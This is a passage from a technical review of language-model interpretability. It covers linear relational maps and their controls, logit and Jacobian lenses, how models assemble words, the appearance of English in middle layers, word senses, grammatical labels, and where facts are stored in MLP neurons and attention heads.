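All these methods add something to the hidden state before reading it. A map built for capitals might produce a capital whatever state it receives, so the answer "Rome" could come from the map rather than the state. Testing on new subjects rules out the simplest form of this problem, since a map estimated from eight countries was not fitted to the answer for a ninth. The map could still produce a default answer that happens to be correct.

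One control sets β = 0, which reduces the LRE to its constant, so it gives the same answer for every subject. On GPT-J, the constant alone still matched the model's answer 17 per cent of the time on average, compared with 59 per cent for the full LRE.

Rohweder and colleagues examined the two terms separately on OLMo. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and 24 athletes, and replaced the subject term in several ways while keeping the relation's constant:

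| Subject term added to the constant | Capitals right (of 22) | Sports right (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| The relation's own | 12 | 22 |
| From a related relation (largest city, or playing position) | 12 | 21 |
| From the relation-blind entity lens | 7 | 21 |
| From the entity lens for a different subject | 0 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 6 |

The constant alone never gives the right capital, and neither does the constant combined with another country's subject term, so the information about which country it is must come from the hidden state. The constant determines the kind of answer, as in the toy example. Combining the constant for capitals with a subject term for largest cities still gives 12 capitals. Sports have few possible answers, and the constant alone is right a quarter of the time.

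A second control is to apply each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation, as Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) did in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. Most maps did best on their own relation, but several were more than 70 per cent accurate on a different one. For example, the map from occupations to a stereotypical gender overlaps with the map from university degrees to gender. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country something belongs to, rather than specific relations. A correct reading from a map labelled "country of this food" is therefore weak evidence that the model represents that particular relation.

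They also compared the learned maps with always guessing the most common answer. On new subjects from 79 relations, the maps were right 42 per cent of the time on average and the guess 30 per cent. The maps did better than the guess on 49 relations, tied on 8 and did worse on 22. This is a good reason to report the most common answer's share beside any accuracy figure.

For their trained probe, Valer and colleagues shuffled the hidden states so that each sentence received the state of another. In Llama, agreement on truth fell from 0.94 to 0.49. They also measured whether the model's answers vary enough to make the test meaningful:

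collapse = 1 − H(average of the answer distributions) + average of H(each answer distribution)

H is entropy, scaled between 0 and 1. If the model confidently gives the same answer to every sentence, both entropies are 0 and the score is 1. If it is confident but splits its answers evenly, the first entropy is 1 and the score is 0. Gemma scored 0.91 on subjectivity, so a probe could closely match its answers without using any information from the sentence.

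The edits provide a different kind of control, because a map that supplied the answers itself should not help change the model's answers. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, inverted LREs to find a direction for each answer, such as "located in France", in the subject representation. On Llama-2-7B, these directions classified new subjects with 81 per cent accuracy, against 73 per cent for a linear classifier trained on labels. They also changed the model's answer 78 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the classifier. The test did not include relations in which each subject has its own answer, such as a country's capital.

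A linear relation may allow the model to produce an answer when it has no fact to recall. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models 200 questions about invented entities for each of 15 relations. The more linear the relation, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For example, one model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. Lu and colleagues suggest that a shared linear structure makes a plausible answer easy to produce for any subject. The number of likely answers could also explain part of the pattern, since a relation with a few common answers is easy both to fit with a linear map and to guess.

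None of these controls shows whether the hidden state contains the fact. W comes from the slopes of the model's later layers, and for GPT-J it has more than 16 million entries, so it could store many associations, such as one that turns an "Italy" direction into a "Rome" direction. The state would then need to contain only the country's identity. The failure of the LRE on input embeddings does not rule this out, because the early layers may be needed only to combine the pieces of a name into one recognisable entity. A successful linear reading shows that the hidden state and the later layers together determine the answer in a simple way, but not how much each contributes.

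## What word meaning and grammar can be read from the middle layers?

To continue a sentence, a model has to identify each word, determine its meaning in context, and work out what kind of word can come next, as well as recall facts about the entities mentioned. Vocabulary projection recovers much of the word meaning from the middle layers, though often in English when the text is in another language. Grammar is harder to read, and the result depends on what a researcher looks for in the list of projected tokens.

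### Labels and lists of examples

When a model is about to produce an adjective, the decoded list might contain the label "adjective", or it might consist of adjectives such as "strange" and "heavy". A toy example with hidden states of two numbers shows that either can happen without the other. The first measures how well an adjective would fit next, and the second measures how much the text is about grammar.

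| Token | Row of W_U | Logit for state (1, 0) | Logit for state (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| strange | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0 |
| heavy | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 | 0 |
| adjective | (0, 2) | 0 | 2.0 |
| noun | (0, 1.8) | 0 | 1.8 |

Searching for the label "adjective" finds nothing in the state (1, 0), even though that state will lead to an adjective. Counting the adjectives at the top of the list gives zero for the state (0, 1), because the word "adjective" is itself a noun. A researcher who runs only one of these tests can therefore miss what the other would find.

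Meanings can also appear as lists of examples. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a comma-separated list of words. After "shark" alone, the Jacobian lens returned "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it returned mostly animal names, many of which the model had not yet read. A single colour word then displaced most of the animals. A test that checked only for the word "animal" could miss the category.

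When a model reads a list of examples, such as animals, the lens's top tokens may only be predictions of the next item, which is probably another animal. Some of the early guesses in nostalgebraist's grids similarly had the right part of speech for the next word. Lists of unrelated words are more informative, because a word that has already appeared is unlikely to come next. At any given comma in these lists, about six of the words read so far were still among the lens's top 25 tokens in at least one layer.

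### How pieces become a word

The model has to identify a word before a hidden state can represent its meaning, and the tokenizer often makes this harder by splitting the word into pieces unrelated to that meaning. Llama-2-7B splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the layer at which the whole word becomes readable. They took words that have their own token, such as "cats", split them artificially into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", and decoded the hidden state at the last piece.

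Their lens works like the logit lens, except that it multiplies the state by the input embedding matrix instead of the unembedding matrix, to identify the word the model has just read rather than the word that comes next. For words that have no token of their own, they used a Patchscope with the prompt "Repeat this word twice" and checked whether the model wrote out the original word.

| Input to Llama-2-7B | Decoded with | Words recovered at the best layers (%) | Words recovered in at least one layer (%) |
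|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, split artificially | Embedding matrix | over 80 (layer 15) | 93 |
| Single-token word with a typo | Embedding matrix | about 40 (around layer 15) | 66 |
| Word that the tokenizer splits | Patchscope | 64 (layers 5–7) | 77 |

The Patchscope may succeed in earlier layers because the state doesn't have to align with an embedding. In all three tests, recovery falls again in later layers. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that by then the state is turning into a prediction of the next word.

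Common combinations of pieces could produce similar results without any recognition of words. To check this, the researchers shuffled the pieces of 10,000 real words to make nonsense words, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two using the hidden state. It was 89 per cent accurate at the last piece and 61 per cent at the one before, so the difference appears mostly once the word is complete.

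The model assembles a word from its pieces in two stages. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the earlier ones. MLP layers then add updates that decode to the whole word, usually a few layers before the hidden state does. When Kaplan and colleagues removed only these updates, which occur in about 5 per cent of layers, recovery of artificially split words fell from 85 to 18 per cent. Removing the same number of random MLP updates had little effect.

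The updates also help the model recall facts. With country names split in two, Llama-2-7B named the right capital 88 per cent of the time. This fell to 74 per cent when the researchers removed random updates and to 41 per cent when they removed the ones that decode to the country's name.

As the whole word becomes readable in the hidden states, its individual tokens become harder to recover. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to recover the current token and the three before it from Llama hidden states. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a word or name, but not at other tokens. In "Star Wars", for example, a probe soon can't recover either "Star" or "Wars" from the state at "Wars".

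This "erasure" leaves the spelling recoverable, since Kaplan and colleagues' Patchscope could write out most words in full from a single state. This suggests that the state identifies the word and the later layers can spell it. Erasure is a poor guide to which words a model recognises. Feucht and colleagues searched 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences that show erasure in Llama-2-7B and found about 1,800. Only 45 per cent were words or names, and the search missed more than 98 per cent of the multi-token words in the articles. In Llama-3-8B, only 5 per cent of the sequences found were words or names.

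An assembled word still has no row in W_U if the tokenizer splits it, so the Jacobian lens shows the unspoken concept "photosynthesis" only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 words to get around this. For each word w, they averaged the hidden states just before the word in passages that lead up to it, giving μ_w, and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. A state that aligns with t_w resembles those that precede the word w. On 126 multi-step questions, the Jacobian lens found far fewer unspoken words as the words' length grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. However, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

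### English words in other languages

The middle layers often decode to English even when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, measured this in Llama-2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. The tasks were translating a word, repeating it, and filling a gap in a sentence. One prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations and then asks for the translation of "fleur". The middle layers decode to "flower", and the last layer decodes to the Chinese character.

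The researchers selected 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of both the Chinese and English words from the logit lens. They repeated the tests with German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English translation. They avoided the tuned lens because it would skip any English step before the answer.

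On translation and gap-filling, neither version of the word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply and fell again, and Chinese overtook it near the end. The pattern held for all three sizes of Llama-2. For translation into Chinese, the 80-layer model went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the decoded distribution | Leading language | Token energy |
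|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits (15 would be uniform) | none | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to 30% |

Token energy measures how much of a hidden state h points in directions that affect the output scores. With u_t as the row of W_U for token t, its square is

E(h)² = mean of cos²(h, u_t) / mean of cos²(u_s, u_t)

The average in the numerator is over all tokens t, and the one in the denominator is over all pairs of tokens s and t. In the layers where English words get the highest probability, token energy is still low, so most of the hidden state has little effect on the decoded words.

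Wendler and colleagues suggest that the English words appear because the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English tokens, since the training data contained so much English. They prefer this to the explanation that the model translates the input into English, processes it in English, and translates the result back.

A toy example shows how the second explanation could produce the same readout. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first stands for the concept of a flower, and the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese. The row for "flower" is (3, 1), and the row for its Chinese equivalent is (2, −1). The state (3, 0) contains nothing about language, yet it gives logits of 9 and 6, so "flower" gets a probability of 0.95. If a later layer changes the state to (3, −3), the logits become 6 and 9, and the Chinese word gets 0.95 instead.

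The low token energy fits this account because it leaves room for information that no token expresses. But it doesn't rule out translation, because a state could contain an English word along with a lot of other information. In the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word instead of after it. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the detour through English is weaker when a language's words have their own tokens. All of the Chinese test words did, compared with 13 per cent of the Russian ones.

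Later experiments moved states between prompts. *RomanLens* (2025) describes a test introduced by *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). One prompt asks for a translation of "elephant", and another asks for "sun" to be translated from French into Hindi. According to *RomanLens*, inserting a state from the elephant prompt into the sun prompt at layers 0 to 15 makes the model produce the Hindi word for elephant. The concept and the output language are therefore separable. However, the model would also produce that word if the inserted state held the English word "elephant" and later layers translated it into Hindi.

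Changing the English directions also affects the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" beside the Chinese answer. Swapping their directions for those of "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long". So the model uses the directions that decode to English words when it answers in Chinese. This result also fits both explanations, because the row for "flower" in the toy example consists mostly of the concept, and swapping it for another English row would mostly swap concepts.

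English function words such as "the" and "of" provide a sharper test because they express hardly any concept, so closeness to a concept cannot easily explain their appearance. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) added up their probabilities in the logit lens during translation from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. The total rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. In translation into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 until layer 23, then reached 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33.

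These results suggest that the middle layers default to English, in addition to representing concepts that languages share. But both examples translate from English, so some of the function words may come from the prompt, and the evidence doesn't yet show that the model "thinks in English". Repeating the measurement on translations between two other languages would show how much of the effect remains.

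### Which sense of a word?

A word such as "bank" has one spelling but several meanings, and the model has to use the context to choose between them. In August 2026, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the hidden states of such words in pairs of sentences. For each model they used between 156 and 167 pairs with unrelated meanings, such as the two kinds of bank, and between 86 and 94 pairs with related ones, such as a mouse and a computer mouse. The table gives the cosine distance between the two states for unrelated meanings, where 0 means that they point the same way:

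| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The hidden states for different word meanings are furthest apart in the middle layers, but the KL divergence between their logit-lens next-token distributions keeps growing and is largest in the late layers. So two states can point in more similar directions while leading to more different predictions. Comparing word meanings by the distance between late hidden states, as many search systems do, may therefore underestimate how well the model separates them.

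It is less clear whether the distances measure word sense. In one of the sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank" and cannot affect the model's state at "bank". The researchers compared the distances with those for ordinary words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama, the distances for the reordered sentences were much smaller, between 0.11 and 0.22. This rules out word order as the explanation, but the larger distances for "bank" could still come from the different words around it, since the reordered sentences all kept the same words. A better comparison would put an unambiguous word in two unrelated sentences.

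Scott and colleagues also copied states from one sentence of a pair into the other. For unrelated meanings, roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the top ten predictions then matched the source sentence with early-layer states, 65 to 80 per cent with middle-layer states and over 94 per cent with late-layer states. The late-layer result is close to guaranteed because the prediction at a position depends only on the final state there. The middle-layer result is more informative because it shows that much of what separates the two predictions is already in the state by then.

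None of these measurements checks whether the lens would name the right sense, for example by listing "money" for one bank and "water" for the other. Gurnee and colleagues come closer with an artificial kind of ambiguity. They replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' embeddings:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

In the early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from country B to country A as α increased. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it instead stayed close to country B as α rose, then switched abruptly to country A. From the same depth, the Jacobian lens ranked at least one of the two names highly even for the most ambiguous blends, which it had not done in earlier layers. The lens can therefore show which interpretation the hidden state has settled on. A real ambiguous word differs because both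 of its senses start from the same embedding.

### Plurals and other word forms

Morphology is the part of grammar that covers word forms, such as the plural "cats" or the noun "teacher" from "teach". *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tests whether a linear map can turn the state s of one form into a prediction of another. It compares the full linear relational embedding, βWs + b, with its matrix alone, Ws. The table gives the faithfulness of each, which is the share of new words for which its prediction matches the model's.

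| Relation and model | Ws alone (%) | Full map (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations, GPT-J | 90 | 95 |
| Other relations, GPT-J | 40 | 61 |
| Plural in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, Llama-7B | 56 | 68 |
| Colour of an object, Llama-7B | 19 | 70 |

The constant contributes little to word forms but a lot to colours. This makes sense because every noun has its own plural, so the map must preserve the identity of the word, which a constant cannot do. Objects share a small set of colours, and a constant can make the common ones more likely. For colours, adding just the constant to the unchanged hidden state matched the model 45 per cent of the time.

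Scoring only the first token could also inflate these results. If the tokenizer splits a plural into its stem and an ending, a map that only repeats the stem is counted as correct. Xia and Kalita found that, in GPT-J, their map generally ranked the correct full form above the bare stem. The risk is greater in languages whose words the tokenizer splits more often.

High scores mean that "cats" is easy to compute from the state at "cat" when the prompt requires a plural. They don't show that the state at "cats" would decode to "plural", or that the model itself uses a map like this one. Xia and Kalita did not edit the states to test whether it does.

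### Grammatical labels appear when the question asks for them

Gurnee and colleagues tested directly for labels, the words that name a property of a text. They gave Claude the same passage after one of two questions. The first asked for the next word, which requires the model to respect the property without naming it. The second asked for the property's name. They then counted the positions in the passage where the label was among the Jacobian lens's top ten tokens.

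In a passage that called for an adjective, the model correctly continued with "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. After the question "What part of speech do you think the next word will be?", adjective labels appeared at three positions. For a passage set in the past, "past" appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. Four other passages tested British or American spelling, formality, singular or plural, and tone. In these, the label appeared at few or no positions when the model was asked for the next word, and at several when it was asked to name the property. The predicted next word fitted the property in every case.

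So the model can use a grammatical property whose label is absent from the list. The published examples are six single passages, and they include counts for only the correct label. If "noun" and "verb" also rose when the question mentioned parts of speech, some of the effect would come from the topic of the question. The experiment also didn't count the adjectives in the list. The final layers must rank some adjectives highly just before "unacceptable", or the model would not have produced one.

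A second experiment, with 24 texts for each of four properties, shows more clearly that a property's label can appear in the Jacobian lens without the property being present, and vice versa. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine, for example, that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense. This raised the label's lens score by several standard deviations in most cases, but hardly changed the output of a linear probe for the real tense, from which they had removed the part the lens can read. A sentence that really was in the past tense moved the probe's output by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

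To see what else the lens leaves out, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that breaks hidden states into sums of many directions called features. They projected each feature through the Jacobian lens and calculated the excess kurtosis of its scores z over the vocabulary:

κ = mean of (z − μ)⁴ / σ⁴ − 3

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. κ is high when a few tokens score far above the rest. A feature for numerical limits had a κ of 20.9, and its top tokens included "limits", "Limit" and equivalents in other languages. Even at the best layer, only about 15 per cent of features passed the researchers' threshold, not counting those that mainly promote a particular next token.

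The features with low values were mostly syntactic or helped the model keep track of its place in a text. One responded to the variable in a loop that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in a citation, and a third to section headings in academic papers. Their top tokens were unrelated to these functions, so the lens showed neither a label nor a list of examples.

The 15 per cent figure may still be too low for grammar, because kurtosis (κ) is higher for features that single out a few words. A feature that slightly raised the scores of thousands of adjectives would have a low κ even if every word at the top of its list were an adjective. The Jacobian lens may also fail to show some grammar, as Ostrow and colleagues' theory predicts for word class.

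## Do readable words show where a fact is stored?

If "Rome" is among the words decoded at the end of "the Colosseum", some part of the model must link the building to the city. It is tempting to conclude that the layer where "Rome" first becomes readable stores this fact. That conclusion combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What else could explain that evidence |
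|---|---|---|
| The hidden state contains "Rome" in a readable form | "Rome" ranks high in a vocabulary projection | The lens supplies the answer, or the name suggests it |
| A certain layer put it there | "Rome" disappears when researchers remove that layer's update | The layer only prepares the state for a later layer that writes "Rome" |
| Certain weights store the link | These weights turn a state without "Rome" into one with it | The input vectors hold the link, and the weights only select it |
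| Editing those weights changes the fact | After the edit, the model answers "Paris" | An edit almost anywhere could override the original answer |

The attributes rate, the share of top decoded tokens that come from text about the entity, supports only the first claim. To test the others, researchers have to decode the weights themselves, remove parts of the computation, or change the weights.

### MLP layers as memories

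The usual candidates for storing facts are the MLP layers. Leaving out constants, an MLP layer in a model such as GPT-2 computes its update m from the state x in two steps:

a_i = f(k_i · x)

m = Σ a_i v_i

Each neuron has its own pair of fixed weight vectors, k_i and v_i, and f is a nonlinear function. The key k_i determines which states activate the neuron, and the neuron adds the value vector v_i to the residual stream when active. A 2021 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues therefore described MLP layers as key-value memories. As *Summing Up the Facts* recounts, the group's 2022 paper extended this by showing that the layers gradually update the model's distribution over next words.

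Because the projection is linear, the words that a layer promotes are a weighted sum of the words that its neurons promote:

W_U m = Σ a_i W_U v_i

Each W_U v_i depends only on the weights, so a researcher can decode every neuron without running the model on any text. In the 2022 paper's human annotation, GPT-2's value vectors were clearly more readable than random vectors.

The words a value vector promotes are only part of a fact. The GPT-2 vector that promotes "drinks", "coffee" and "tea", for example, doesn't link those words to a subject. For a single neuron to store the Colosseum's location, its key would have to match the Colosseum and its value vector would have to promote "Rome".

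*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post from Anthropic, describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The word decoded from the neuron's value vector is right both times, but it doesn't show which facts the neuron helps to recall, because that depends on the neuron's key and on the earlier layers that produced the state the key matches.

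The same neuron illustrates a technical trap. GPT-2's nonlinear function keeps a_i above about −0.17, so a neuron hardly ever subtracts its value vector. In many newer models, a_i is the product of two numbers, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and it can be strongly negative. The neuron then adds −v_i, whose projection is

W_U (−v_i) = −(W_U v_i)

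When a neuron adds its vector v_i with a negative sign, the ranking reverses, and the neuron promotes the words at the bottom of the list for v_i. The "John" neuron adds its vector only with a negative sign, so anyone who read just the top of its list would miss "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates, of the kind common in earlier research, doesn't include "John" either.

### Neurons with one job and facts spread over many

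For years, most researchers doubted that individual neurons were worth reading, mainly because of superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that this theory was mostly wrong. According to Cammarata, a neuron that seems to mix unrelated things usually started with one concept and extended to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

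The essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90 per cent of poles had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

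The increase from 1.7 to 70 per cent comes from better tools and perhaps also from a looser standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to mix concepts (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*).

Shone and Dunlap tested a narrower claim by looking at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The "John" neuron passes this test because it adds one concept each time, even though it takes part in two unrelated facts.

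Neither result means that single neurons store facts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. Facts are therefore spread across many neurons, but the related concepts are readable.

Even a neuron with one clear job may not promote a readable word. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, measured this on a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters, trained so that its MLP layers would be easy to interpret. Each unit in these layers combines two detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

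A × B ("A and B")

A × (1 − B) ("A and not B")

Extra penalties during training push the detectors towards 0 or 1 and stop them from getting stuck at one value. Oskin then compared how often a detector responds clearly to its input with how often the resulting update decodes to a nameable category:

| Property | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| The detector is usually close to 0 or 1, and varies with the text | 78 |
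| The update is nameable with the logit lens | 38.7 |
| The update is nameable with the logit lens or a tuned lens | 65.3 |

The tuned lens helped most in the middle of the network, where it raised the share of nameable units in one layer from 15 to 73 per cent. In the last layer, only about 10 per cent of units were nameable. A format mismatch cannot be the cause, because the state there is already in the output format. Oskin found that these units make small adjustments to the scores of many tokens, so the absence of readable words is poor evidence that a unit does nothing specific. These figures come from one small model and a single training run.

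Oskin's model also shows why searching for a single important unit can fail. Removing any single "A and B" unit typically had no effect on the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, but removing all of them raised the loss by 0.65 nats. To find out how the units shared this effect, Oskin removed one layer's units and restored only the strongest few directions of their combined update. In the first layer, four directions restored 95 per cent of the effect, because many units were near-copies of each other. In layers 9 and 10, the same recovery took about 256 directions. The most active direction in layer 10 restored only 3.7 per cent, so choosing units by how strongly they activate would have found the wrong ones.

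### Reading an attention head's weights

Attention heads have weights too, and these can also hold associations. When a head attends to a position, it multiplies the state there by a fixed matrix W_VO and adds the result to the position that is attending. In 2022, Guy Dar and colleagues proposed a way to interpret such matrices in terms of tokens, and Geva and colleagues applied it to the heads of GPT-2 and GPT-J:

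G = E W_VO Eᵀ

E has one row per token and is used to convert tokens to vectors at the model's input and vectors back to tokens at its output. The entry of G in row s and column t is the logit that the head would give to token t if its input were the embedding of token s. In GPT-2, each head's G has more than 2.5 billion entries.

In a toy example with two-number vectors, "Colosseum" is (1, 0), "Rome" is (0, 1), and

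W_VO = [0 2; 0 0]

Reading "Colosseum" gives (1, 0) W_VO = (0, 2), which raises the logit of "Rome" by 2. Reading "Rome" gives (0, 0), which raises no logits, so the association works in only one direction. *Summing Up the Facts* suggests that this partly explains the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

Geva and colleagues applied the method to extraction events, in which a layer's attention update ranks the model's answer first. They checked whether the answer was among the ten highest entries in a head's row for any token of the entity's name. At least one head had this mapping in its weights for 30.2 per cent of events in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J. By comparison, if all 25 heads in one layer of GPT-2 had random rows, a four-token name would produce a match about 2 per cent of the time.

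The mappings in GPT-2 were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The heads that appeared most often each contained hundreds of mappings. Geva and colleagues conclude that attention heads store factual associations, contrary to the common belief that only MLP layers do.

The conclusion needs two qualifications. Some of these mappings, such as "Hiro" to "Japanese", contain no fact about a particular person. The formula also uses the tokens' original embeddings, while a real head reads states that earlier layers have changed. A head may therefore extract the answer without having a visible mapping for it, or have a visible mapping that it never uses.

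### Removing layers

To find which layers produce the related words, Geva and colleagues zeroed the MLP or attention updates at the last token of the name, ten layers at a time, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Zeroing early MLP updates lowered the rate by about 88 per cent on average, while zeroing attention updates lowered it by less than 30 per cent. If the rate started near 50 per cent, an 88 per cent reduction would leave about 6 per cent, close to the 4.1 per cent for the mean embedding of the name's tokens. GPT-J showed a similar pattern.

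This is strong evidence that the words depend on the early MLP layers, but weaker evidence that those layers store them. Ten missing updates could leave the state in a form that later layers can't process. The first layers also do a lot of general preparation, and removing it would damage recall even if the facts were stored elsewhere. In a related test, the researchers gave the attention layers the raw embeddings of the words outside the name, and attention extracted the answer for only about 5 per cent of the queries. When they used the states after one layer instead, this rose to 59 per cent.

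Blocking attention, rather than cancelling updates, shows when information moves. In the middle and upper layers, preventing the final position from attending to the name lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the model first collects what the question asks for and then gets the answer from the name. Geva and colleagues note that the experiment tests where information travels, not where it is stored. Some information may also have reached other positions before the block.

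Nanda's team at Google DeepMind looked for the stored associations more directly, using a much narrower task. They gave Pythia-2.8B the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The model put more than 50 per cent probability on the right sport for each of them. The team then replaced parts of the model with simpler ones and recorded how often the result still chose the right sport:

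| What remains of the model | Right sport (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100 |
| Layers up to 16, then a classifier built from the weights of one head | 98 |
| The same classifier applied after layer 6 | about 90 |
| The name alone as input, no attention from layer 2 onwards, classifier after layer 6 | 85 |
| The same, with more MLP layers before the classifier | up to 94 |

The researchers built the classifier without training it, by multiplying the head's matrix by the rows of W_U for the three sports. The classifier therefore reads the state the same way the head does. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

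The fourth row isolates the lookup. The embeddings and the first two layers (0 and 1) mainly combine the name's tokens. For two-token names, the result is roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. The next five MLP layers (2 to 6) turn this sum into a state from which the sport can be read.

A simple argument shows why a linear classifier can't do this job by itself. Suppose Alex Smith and Sam Jones play baseball, while Alex Jones and Sam Smith play football. Applied to a sum of two name vectors, a linear classifier gives each player a score of the form

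score(first name) + score(surname)

The two baseball players' scores then have the same total as the two football players' scores, because both pairs contain the same four names. No threshold can therefore separate the two groups. Separating them requires a nonlinear step that responds to the combination of names, and in the simplified model only the MLP layers can perform one.

For this kind of fact, the experiment therefore supports the third claim, that certain weights store the link, much better than a decoded list could. But the location is approximate. The match with the full model kept improving as the team added layers, so they could have ended the lookup at almost any layer from 4 to 15. The team also acknowledges that some athletes may have passed the 50 per cent threshold through lucky guesses by the model.

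### Recall as a sum of partial answers

The final answer may not come from any one component. *Summing Up the Facts* studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8B and split the output of each attention head by the position it came from. A head's update to the final position is a weighted sum over the positions j that it attends to:

head output = Σ A_j x_j W_VO

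Here A_j is the attention paid to position j, and x_j is the state there. Projecting each term separately shows how much of a head's effect on the answer comes from the entity's name and how much comes from the words that specify the relation. The study found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads get at least ten times as much of the answer's logit from the name as from the relation. They extract attributes of the entity whether or not the question asks for them.
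- Relation heads show the opposite ratio. They promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, almost regardless of the entity.
- Mixed heads do both.
- At the final position, MLP layers promote many answers of the right kind, but don't favour the correct one.

A toy example with one subject head and one relation head shows how partial answers can add up to a clear result:

| Token | Logit from subject head | Logit from relation head | Sum | Probability |
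|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.79 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.11 |

With either head alone, "Italy" would tie with another word at a probability of 0.47. Together, the heads put it well ahead.

The relation head promotes "Italy" although it has no information about the Colosseum. A researcher who projected its update and found "Italy" near the top could easily conclude that this head had retrieved the fact. To test whether relation heads in Pythia work independently of the entity, the study replaced the outputs of the strongest ones with their outputs on other prompts. On average, this did not reduce the model's accuracy. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the entity.

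Subject heads can mislead in a different way. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still adds a lot to the score of "basketball". This head retrieves a fact about Jordan, but not the one needed to complete the prompt.

The study used a small handwritten dataset and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. It found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models. If recall generally works this way, there may be no single component that stores a fact. The link between the Colosseum and Italy may be stored in the early MLP layers and a subject head, while much of the lead "Italy" has over other answers comes from components that would promote "Italy" for any building.

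### Facts in the embeddings

MLP layers can also be essential for recall without storing any facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows this in one-layer transformers trained on invented facts. Each of 4,096 subjects has a randomly assigned answer for each of up to 16 relations, so the model can't infer the answers from a pattern.
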